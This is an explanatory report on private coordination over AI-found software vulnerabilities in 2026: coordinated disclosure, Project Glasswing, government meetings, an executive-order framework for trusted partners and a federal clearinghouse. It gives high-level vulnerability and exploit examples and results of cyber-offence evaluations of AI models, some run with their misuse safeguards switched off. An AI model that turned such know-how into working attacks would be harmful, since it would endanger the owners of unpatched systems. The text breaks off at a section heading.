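# How governments and companies coordinate in private on software vulnerabilities found by AI

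## Software vulnerabilities, coordinated disclosure and what AI changed

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner did not permit. In 2026, AI models began to find serious vulnerabilities faster than people could fix them. Governments and companies responded by holding closed meetings, giving selected organisations early access to the strongest models and, in the United States, announcing a federal body to collect and sort the reports. Whoever runs such an arrangement strongly influences who learns of a dangerous flaw before the public does.

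### A flaw, an exploit and a patch

An online shop's checkout page might have a box for delivery instructions. The programmer reserved memory for 100 characters but forgot to make the program check the length of the input. The next slot in memory records whether the user is a customer or an administrator. A customer who types 101 characters overwrites that record, and if the last character is the right one, the program treats the customer as an administrator, who can read everyone's orders.

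The missing length check is the vulnerability. The 101-character text is an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Here it is a single line that rejects long instructions, and it protects only the shops that install it. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the people who could write that line do not know about it or do not have a patch ready. The name refers to the zero days they have had to prepare a fix, according to an Associated Press report carried by the American broadcaster WTOP.

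In November 2026 the security start-up Calif published details of a flaw in Java, a programming language that banks, airlines and government agencies rely on. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) explains that when a certain decoding routine receives 64 letters "A" and an equals sign, it writes 64 bytes into a space that may hold as few as 50. Usually the program crashes. Calif showed that an attacker who first arranges what lies in the neighbouring memory can take control of the server instead. Much of the skill in hacking has traditionally gone into turning a flaw into a working exploit.

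### Coordinated disclosure

Someone who discovers the shop's missing check could post it on the internet the same day. This would warn the shops, but thieves could exploit the flaw while the shops waited for a patch. If the finder says nothing, the flaw stays open for the next person who finds it. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the vulnerability, then tells the public after a patch or an agreed time. The embargo is the period when everyone who knows keeps quiet. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry's convention as publishing 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. Users need the weeks after a patch to install it, but attackers can use them to compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong.

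If one company makes the program and all its copies, the finder and that company can settle all this between them. Often they cannot, because several suppliers ship the same code, as with Java. The faulty routine is in OpenJDK, an open-source project whose code many firms build into their own versions of Java. Financial Express' *Why a new security flaw in Java has triggered urgent advisories worldwide* lists versions from Oracle, Amazon, Red Hat, Microsoft, SAP and several others. Red Hat was still preparing its patches after Amazon had issued fixes. The first supplier to publish exposes the customers of every supplier that is not ready. Somebody therefore has to work out which products contain the code, reach all their makers and get them to agree on a date to publish. In open-source software, the person who receives the report is a maintainer, who looks after the program, often unpaid.

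In the Java case, Calif did much of this itself. It told Oracle about the flaw a month before publication, according to Financial Express' *Oracle Java faces cyber attack risk*, and worked with Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and with agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This account comes from Calif. Oracle did not respond to Volz and Freedman's request for comment for *AI helps find major security bug in Java*.

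### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, and gave it only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user directed it to. In their comparison on flaws in the Firefox browser, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. They also reported that engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit overnight and had a complete one the next morning.

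Outsiders could check little of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of documents. The hashes will let anyone confirm later that the company already held a given document, but not that the document is correct.

One claim did leave public evidence. Carlini and colleagues described a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) traced the fix to a 25 March entry in OpenBSD's public records and found that the surrounding code was indeed that old. He also quoted Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel and Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely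 used tool for transferring data. Both said that the AI-written reports they received had gone from mostly worthless to numerous and often good. Neither was talking about Mythos Preview in particular, so their statements are better evidence of a general change than of Anthropic's claims for one model.

On 22 May Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated the count on 2 June as the partners' findings. The partners, who get access to the model through Project Glasswing, were searching their own software. Anthropic published no outside audit of the total, but it did give figures for a few partners. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical.

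In a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, Anthropic's model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and of high or critical severity. Nearly four in ten of the model's top ratings were therefore wrong, mostly because the flaw was real but less serious. Carlini and colleagues had reported closer agreement in April, when contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. The samples may differ in kind, but the later one is nearly nine times as large and seems more reliable. Anthropic did not say how its partners had rated their own 10,000 flaws. If they relied on the model's ratings, the true number of serious flaws could be considerably lower,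 though still in the thousands.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The tests measured skill at attacking systems, which overlaps with, but differs from, finding new flaws in widely used software. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of expert-level exercises that required it to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete exercises at that level before April 2025. AISI also ran "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI declined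 to say whether it could attack a well-defended system.

By December AISI had run a much harder test, with a more worrying result. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

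Several conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off their safeguards against misuse, the network had automated protection but no security team, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that should have required further attacks to reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warning against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Yet Help Net Security reports that he considered a break-in at some British companies by one of these models, working without human help, to be possible and "perhaps likely", because his agency often sees weak security. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the results cannot be used to compare OpenAI with Anthropic.

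OpenAI also made the largest claim of late 2026 about finding flaws. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, says that one automated run found 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs Android phones and much of the cloud. Each would let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, and the system drafted a patch for every flaw. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) adds that there were 2,308 candidates, of which AI agents could reproduce 1,724. Human reviewers checked an early batch of 200 supposed successes and found that 20 had reached full control through a different zero-day from the one the agent was working on. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the report reads partly as marketing,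 since OpenAI never named the model. The best outside check is that the kernel's maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws by the end of the ten-day exercise.

The Java flaw is better confirmed. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* that Oracle credited two Calif researchers with the discovery and that CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told organisations to patch at once. Oracle scored the flaw's severity at 8.1 out of 10, while Calif had scored it at 9.2. Calif is the only source for the claim that the discovery took about an hour of one researcher's time and under $200 of computing. Reporters differ over which tool was used. Otto names Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and Volz and Freedman name the model GPT-6 Cyber, though they may be describing the same set-up.

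Finding vulnerabilities also takes less skill than it used to. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on that more than 40,000 websites use, which took him six hours. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, cite the technology news site The Register in reporting that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been publicly disclosed that year by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. That count includes flaws that people found without AI, so it measures the workload of those who patch, but not AI's share of it.

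### Why the response moved behind closed doors

Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete to sell cloud computing, but a flaw in Java affects all of them at once. None of them gains much from fixing its own copy first and announcing the fix, because its customers also run other firms' software that contains the same code. Rivals in this position need to talk quickly, before the public learns of the flaw.

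AI makes flaws easier to find, so several groups may find the same one without knowing of each other. ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw* reports that in November multiple research teams, including Rapid7 and Wiz Research, independently discovered a flaw that had been in the web server program NGINX since 2015. The article credits the AI platform Xint with finding it first. By the end of OpenAI's Linux exercise, people were already reporting and publicly discussing 299 of its 948 flaws. Some of that discussion may have followed OpenAI's own reports, but some probably came from other finders. When groups don't coordinate, the maintainer receives duplicate reports, and the first group to publish ends the embargo for everyone.

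Criminals also find vulnerabilities with AI. Google said in May that it had stopped a criminal group from using a zero-day that the group had found with the help of an AI model, according to an Associated Press report published by WTOP. Google did not name the group or the affected company, so the claim rests on Google's account.

Publicizing a flaw before it is patched would give such groups time to exploit it, and AI has shortened the time they need. Gal Elbaz of the security firm Oligo Security told Otto that developing an initial exploit for the Java flaw had taken just a few hours. Calif withheld exploit details for particular products even after Oracle released its patch, to give users time to upgrade.

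The same evidence also counts against long secrecy. A flaw that a novice can find in six hours is hard to keep secret, and a longer embargo leaves the owners of vulnerable systems unaware for longer that they should take precautions. Private coordination helps defenders only if they use the time to produce and install patches before someone else finds the flaw.

A convening is a closed meeting, or a standing closed group, that a government body or company calls to share AI-discovered vulnerabilities or plan the response to them. The body or company that calls it is the convenor, and it decides whom to admit. Convenings take three forms. The simplest is the one-off meeting. For example, Hindustan Times' *US, South Korea issue urgent advisories* reports, citing the Yonhap news agency, that South Korea's presidential office held an emergency session with government agencies over the Java flaw.

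Restricted-access programmes last longer and give their members a tool as well as information. An AI company lets chosen organisations use a model it withholds from the public, and they use it to search their own code for vulnerabilities and share what they learn. The leading example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 partners. In June, Anthropic extended it to roughly 150 more, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements first.

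A clearinghouse is a standing body that receives vulnerability reports, checks them, removes duplicates and passes them to those who can write the patches. The United States announced Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for AI-discovered vulnerabilities, on 14 July 2026.

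## Who calls the meetings and who is admitted

In 2026 the US treasury secretary, the vice-president and central bankers held closed meetings about the vulnerabilities AI could find. Anthropic ran its own standing group and published a rough test for admission to it. The White House wrote rules for early government access to new models but kept them private, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from unnamed sources.

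### The bank meeting of 7 April

On the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the country's largest banks at the Treasury. The fullest account is Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), whose sources asked for anonymity because the discussions were private.

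Bessent and Powell arranged the meeting at short notice. One of Reuters' unnamed sources said in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* that the invitations went out while most of the chief executives were in Washington. Many had come for a gathering of the Financial Services Forum, an advocacy group of the biggest lenders. Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important, meaning that trouble at any one could endanger the wider financial system. That was probably the main reason for inviting them, though convenience may have played a part.

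Bloomberg named five chief executives whom Bessent and Powell had summoned: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend. The list may be incomplete, since Bloomberg wrote that those summoned "include" these five. The Federal Reserve declined to comment, and the Treasury did not immediately respond.

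The same unnamed sources said those who called the meeting wanted the banks to understand the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions. Neither Bloomberg nor Reuters reported a more specific demand, such as a deadline for installing patches or a promise to share flaws with other banks. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the worry was about the financial system rather than the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was challenging the label in court.

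Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News on the record three days later that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had said it restricted the model because the model itself was dangerous. Both accounts could be true, since a source told Reuters that the company had briefed senior officials before the release. But Hassett's remark is weak evidence that the government made the decision.

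Little is public about what the banks did after the meeting. In May TheWrap listed Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley among some 40 companies with access to Mythos. Those are four of the five banks Bloomberg had named, but TheWrap did not say when they got access, so they may have had it before the meeting. JPMorgan, whose chief executive was absent, was a member of Project Glasswing from the start.

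Banks that were not invited had to rely on the press and their lawyers. On 15 April the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent out a memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), advising companies to list all their software, install patches faster, check their suppliers and divide their networks so that one break-in could not spread. The firm added that none of this advice was new. An uninvited bank lost a few days at most if Bessent and Powell gave only a general warning. It would have lost much more time if they had described specific unpatched flaws, but no public account reports that they did.

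### The vice-president's call

TheWrap also reported, drawing on other outlets, that Vice President JD Vance held a conference call in April with five heads of large technology companies: Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Vance told them, "We all need to work together on this." People familiar with the call said he feared attacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments were not equipped to handle.

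There may have been two calls. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Vance and Bessent held a call with executives a week before the release, asking about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. CNBC and TheWrap both list Altman, Amodei, Nadella and Pichai as participants. CNBC also lists the heads of the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, but does not mention Musk. TheWrap places its call in the same week as a Bloomberg report that unauthorised users had got into Mythos, which suggests it took place after the release. If there was only one call, one of these accounts has the date wrong.

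The call had larger consequences than the bank meeting, if the reports are right. Vance had championed President Trump's policy of deregulating AI, and TheWrap reported that a White House briefing on Mythos made him increasingly concerned. By May the administration was considering an executive order on oversight of the most advanced systems, and had reportedly asked Anthropic to pause admitting new organisations to Mythos.

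### Project Glasswing

A company, Anthropic, convenes Project Glasswing. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase were among the first members. Reuters and Sullivan & Cromwell put the initial membership at about 40 organisations, while Anthropic said in June that it was roughly 50. The lower figure may exclude the launch partners Anthropic announced.

When Anthropic extended the programme on 2 June, it chose organisations in more than 15 countries. It looked for members from industries the first group had hardly covered, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of the newcomers were vendors, meaning companies or nonprofits whose code many other organisations depend on.

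Anthropic justified its choice of partners by saying that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a loose test, because Anthropic did not say how it made the estimates, and "most" leaves room for partners chosen for another reason. Applicants can still infer that the scale of potential harm matters. A firm that supplies software to thousands of hospitals has a much stronger case for admission than any one of those hospitals.

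Anthropic's announcement did not list the security requirements for new members. Some requirements are necessary, because a member with poor security could let an intruder use the model. But a well-funded bank can meet strict requirements more easily than a volunteer who maintains a program.

The members' duties are less clear than the conditions of entry. Anthropic reported that members had used the model on a large scale, shared information and good practice with one another, and worked with third parties to check its findings, but it did not say which of these activities were required. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, Anthropic committed at the launch to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which vulnerabilities its partners had fixed. Anthropic also suggested that an independent body of companies and public agencies might eventually be better suited to run the work.

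The June extension came weeks after the reported government request to pause. Anthropic said it had first worked closely with its partners, open-source maintainers and the US government. This suggests that officials had dropped their objection or accepted a compromise, but neither side has published the request, so this is an inference from the order of events.

The government intervened more forcefully ten days later. The trade journalist Phil Muncaster reported in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (2026) that a US export ban had locked all non-American users out of Anthropic's most powerful models. Anthropic's own headline described a broader directive to suspend "all access" to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Project Glasswing's members had been using the older Mythos Preview, so it is unclear whether the foreign members lost their access. The episode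 does show that a company can choose its members only as long as its government allows it.

### Trusted partners under the executive order

On the day Anthropic announced the extension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gives the government a formal role in choosing the first users of new models. It directed a group of agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework for developers of "covered frontier models", AI models with especially advanced skills in cyberattack and defence. The agencies assess models with classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which ones qualify.

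Under the framework in section 3(b) of the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer may also work with the government to select "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

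Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not at public release, as the press often reports. Suppose a developer wants software suppliers to start using a model on 1 March. It could give the government access from 30 January and settle the list of suppliers with officials in the meantime. The order sets no date for public release, so the suppliers could have the model a week or a year before the public does.

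Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing a compulsory licence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an earlier draft had a 90-day window and that Trump had walked away from it the month before. The government was already testing unreleased models before the order. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that five leading developers had agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had completed more than 40 assessments. The order gave the government a formal role in choosing who receives a model next.

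### The framework since August

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. A White House official said that the framework was ready on time and that the government was dealing with "many more" companies than those three. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed on 3 August that the White House would meet industry the next day, but gave no details of the framework's contents.

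Companies sent staff to the White House on 4 August to go over the finished text of its AI framework. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, citing people familiar with the plans, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia among those present. One of her sources said only a handful of companies were in the room for the discussion. She reported that the companies that took part agreed to the framework.

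Three unnamed sources told Axios that the administration would not publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The tests and the threshold for covered models are classified under the order, but the framework is not. When Axios raised this difference, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

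Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which is based on accounts from several people briefed on the meetings. According to them, a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, but the text does not clearly define the last two conditions. Developers of less advanced systems appeared likely to fall outside the framework. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Axios also reported that "employees" would have limited access. Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff, so a company could not freely use its new model while the government examined it.

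The sources could not say who the trusted partners would be, or whether a foreign government could be one. Neither question had a public answer two months later. On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not released the framework's text. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

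Critics also doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made the charge in the title of *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Mondaq's legal commentary, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, said more cautiously that a developer that declined could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The June export ban gives these arguments some force because it showed that the government could cut off access to a model by other means. Developers' legal freedom to refuse still matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to identify the risks.

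The White House was more open about a later series of meetings. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord on internal controls and outside audits that six technology companies signed with the president on 29 September. Officials met the six signatories on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House itself named the companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and published the deadlines they had accepted. The accord concerns how companies control their own models, so there were fewer secrets to protect than in a meeting about unpatched flaws. Still, it is hard to see why the White House could publish the attendance list for the December meeting but not the one for August.

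### Meetings outside the United States

Canada's authorities acted within days of their American counterparts. Bloomberg reported that the Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms on 10 April to discuss the risks from Mythos. It also cited a Telegraph report that the Bank of England planned to meet senior bank and insurance executives. As in Washington, the central banks turned first to finance. Central banks already supervise or deal regularly with large lenders, so they know whom to call, whereas a national water authority might have no list of contacts for its suppliers' software.

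Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), which the National Cyber Security Centre and the science ministry run together, also held weekly in-person hackathons in which teams used AI models to search the government's own code. Muncaster reported that the teams scanned public code repositories across nine departments and produced 407 findings, including ways to get past a login, expose data and run an attacker's commands on a government machine.

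The departments already knew about some of the 407 vulnerabilities, and other safeguards limited the danger. Others were zero-days. GC3 reported that the departments had fixed all the critical and high-risk flaws they judged exploitable, and that it had found no sign that anyone had exploited them. Using the models cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Staff time probably cost more, since GC3 found that the models produced candidate flaws faster than people could check them.

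GC3 let each team build its own tools. One team ran ordinary scanning programs first, then used AI models to work out whether several small flaws could be combined into an attack. Another built a six-stage process in which each stage checked the results of the one before. GC3 concluded that many models at or near the frontier were similarly good at scanning code if people divided the work well. If GC3 is right, an organisation excluded from a programme such as Project Glasswing could still find many of the same flaws in its own code if it had skilled staff and a good public model. An organisation without such staff would gain less from the best model than it might hope.

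The hackathons admitted the people responsible for the code, so the same departments could find a flaw and fix it. They also gave up little secrecy, because the code was already public and any outsider could have scanned it. Like the hackathons, South Korea's emergency session on the Java flaw was internal to the government.

### The encryption briefings in December

The latest case concerns a weakness in mathematics that many programs rely on, rather than a flaw in one program. On 2 December, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle issued a joint statement urging organisations to replace their encryption immediately. *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reported that the statement followed private briefings on discoveries made by AI. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said, "Yes, we were briefed on something."

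Who gave the briefings is not public. ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had shared research with the US government, so the company may have been the source of at least some of the information. It is also not certain that all eight signatories heard the same things. They make sense as a group because they run or supply much of the computing that would need new encryption.

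Prince said that administrators should worry about RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, two methods that protect web traffic, private messages and online banking. Both depend on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. If AI found a practical way to reverse them, people who had recorded encrypted messages could read them. Every organisation would have to move to new methods, because no single patch would fix the problem.

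The eight companies can protect their own services, but a hospital or a town council must replace the encryption on its own systems without knowing what prompted the advice. The companies urged immediate action, while the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said that the discoveries did not yet pose an "immediate and widespread threat". The two messages are compatible, because replacing encryption takes a long time and it is sensible to start before the danger arrives. But an outsider deciding whether to spend this year's budget on the change has to trust the companies' judgment that it is urgent.

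### How the convenors choose

| Convening | Convenor | Who took part | Apparent reason for admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank meeting, 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Heads of large banks, five of them named | Importance to the financial system |
| Vance's April call | US vice-president | Heads of at least five technology companies | Control of leading models and widely used software |
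| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | About 200 organisations | Harm that an attack on the member's code could cause, plus adequate security |
| Framework meeting, 4 August | White House | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others | Unpublished; probably the strength of a company's models |
| UK hackathons | GC3 | Teams working on nine departments' code | Responsibility for the code |
| Encryption briefings | Unknown | Cloudflare, and probably the other signatories | Unpublished |

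Most convenors chose organisations for their size, which helps predict how much damage an attack could do but is a poor guide to who can prevent it. The head of a large bank can order staff to install patches faster, but cannot write the patch for an operating system that the bank buys from another company. Anthropic considers how many people depend on a member's code, which is a better guide to who can prevent an attack. A little-known company could qualify if its software runs in enough power stations.

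The governments also relied on existing relationships for their meetings. Bessent and Powell invited banks whose chiefs had mostly come to Washington already, and the White House showed its draft framework to three companies it was already talking to. Using existing contacts is quick, which matters a lot when a new model has just appeared. It also means that officials are unlikely to contact organisations they didn't know before a crisis.

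### Who is left out

Small banks were not at the April meeting and would struggle to meet Anthropic's test, since an attack on one of them would not affect 100 million people. Much of their software comes from outside suppliers, so a patch from a supplier in Project Glasswing would protect them as well as one they wrote themselves. But they get less warning than large banks, which can hire staff and schedule repairs if they know that many urgent patches are coming. A small bank may not find out until the patches arrive.

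Local utilities and rural hospitals are in a similar position, with less money. Section 2(c) of the executive order required CISA to issue directives and guidance to help them and community banks obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The order created no new funding, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would pay for the expanded services. Even with free access to a model, a town's water plant may have nobody who can judge the model's output, and GC3's experience suggests that this is harder than getting access.

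Open-source maintainers can write the patches, so their absence does more harm. Anthropic worked with some of them before the June extension and said that later rounds would give priority to maintainers of critical programs. Until they are members, they cannot use the tool to check their own code and must wait for outsiders to report the flaws it finds.

Foreign operators depend on American decisions. Anthropic's June extension reached more than 15 countries, and the export ban ten days later showed how quickly that could change. When Axios asked about the trusted-partner scheme, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond. A power company in Europe may run the same control software as one in Ohio. If only the American company has early access, the European one must rely on the supplier to send the patch to every customer at once.

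Smaller AI developers, and those that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, worry more about losing business than about missing a warning. Nolan reported that they feared customers would prefer closed models with a "government-approved" label. Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes the same argument in its title and reports that a coalition from left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. The incumbents' advantage may be smaller than these developers fear. Axios' sources said that the framework explicitly places no restriction on open models after release, and Nolan noted that companies catching up with the leaders could benefit from fewer regulatory hurdles.

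### The case for small groups and the case against

A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If, for illustration, each member of a group had an independent 1% chance of leaking an unpatched flaw during an embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40% with 50 members and about 87% with 200. This assumes that every member knows about the flaw, which Project Glasswing does not require, because members search their own code and need not tell the others about each flaw. But a larger Project Glasswing gives intruders more ways to reach the model itself, as in the unauthorised access through an outside vendor that Bloomberg reported.

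A small group can also protect many people if it includes the makers of widely used software, because when they fix a flaw, their customers need only install the patch. Fifty well-chosen suppliers may therefore protect more people than thousands of their customers could by searching for flaws themselves. Anthropic also said in June that it knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. Until such safeguards exist, wider access helps attackers as well as defenders.

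But the benefit is temporary. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing's 200 or so members are at most about one in a thousand of those. If attackers get comparable models before most defenders do, those outside the project will have spent the embargo without the tools they needed. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by selling a code-scanning product that uses its public models, which according to GC3 could be nearly as good as the restricted one for many tasks.

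Officials could also abuse the power to decide who is admitted. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that giving the government a say over early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware cited Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a reason to take the risk seriously. There is no public evidence that officials have used the trusted-partner scheme this way, but a rejected company would find such abuse difficult to prove without a published list of partners or reasons for choosing them. Exclusion may also raise competition-law questions when members are rivals of the excluded firms.

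People with opposing views on AI regulation object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stricter rules for AI, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" in private. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work so that the public can see and question it.

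The reasons for keeping flaws secret do not apply to most admission rules. There is some case for classifying the tests for dangerous models, because a developer might use a published threshold to design a product that falls just below it. But an attacker would gain nothing from knowing that a trusted partner must supply software to hospitals or log who uses a model. Anthropic could publish its 100-million-person test without revealing any vulnerabilities. A utility that fails that test can ask its software supplier to apply, but a company left out of the August meeting could not tell whether its models were too weak, too open or overlooked.

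## The US federal clearinghouse and the industry hubs

Anyone can report a vulnerability to Gold Eagle, Cybersecurity Dive reported when the clearinghouse launched in July. The small firms and volunteers who were not included in the closed meetings can still submit what they find. Much less is public about who receives these reports, how many have arrived and whether any led to a patch. Industry groups had started similar work a few weeks earlier, and security specialists disagree about whether the government needed to start its own effort.

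### What the order requires

Gold Eagle's legal basis is section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409. The order gave the treasury secretary 30 days from 2 June to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". He had to consult the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, and, through their parent departments, the heads of the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

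The clearinghouse must coordinate and "deconflict" scanning, which means preventing organisations from unknowingly searching the same code. It must also discover vulnerabilities itself and validate those that others report. Finally, it must coordinate and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches.

Suppose a bank and a medical software company both plan to search the same open-source login program with an AI model. The clearinghouse would suggest that one of them search something else. If the other company found a flaw, the clearinghouse would confirm that it was real, decide how urgent it was, help the maintainer fix it, and get the patch to everyone who used the program.

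Section 2(d) does not let the clearinghouse compel a supplier to write that patch or a user to install it. It also sets no rules for who may read a report or how long it should stay secret. Section 2(e) required the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to developers of AI tools for detecting vulnerabilities. Such grants would increase the number of flaws found but wouldn't pay anyone to fix them.

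### The launch

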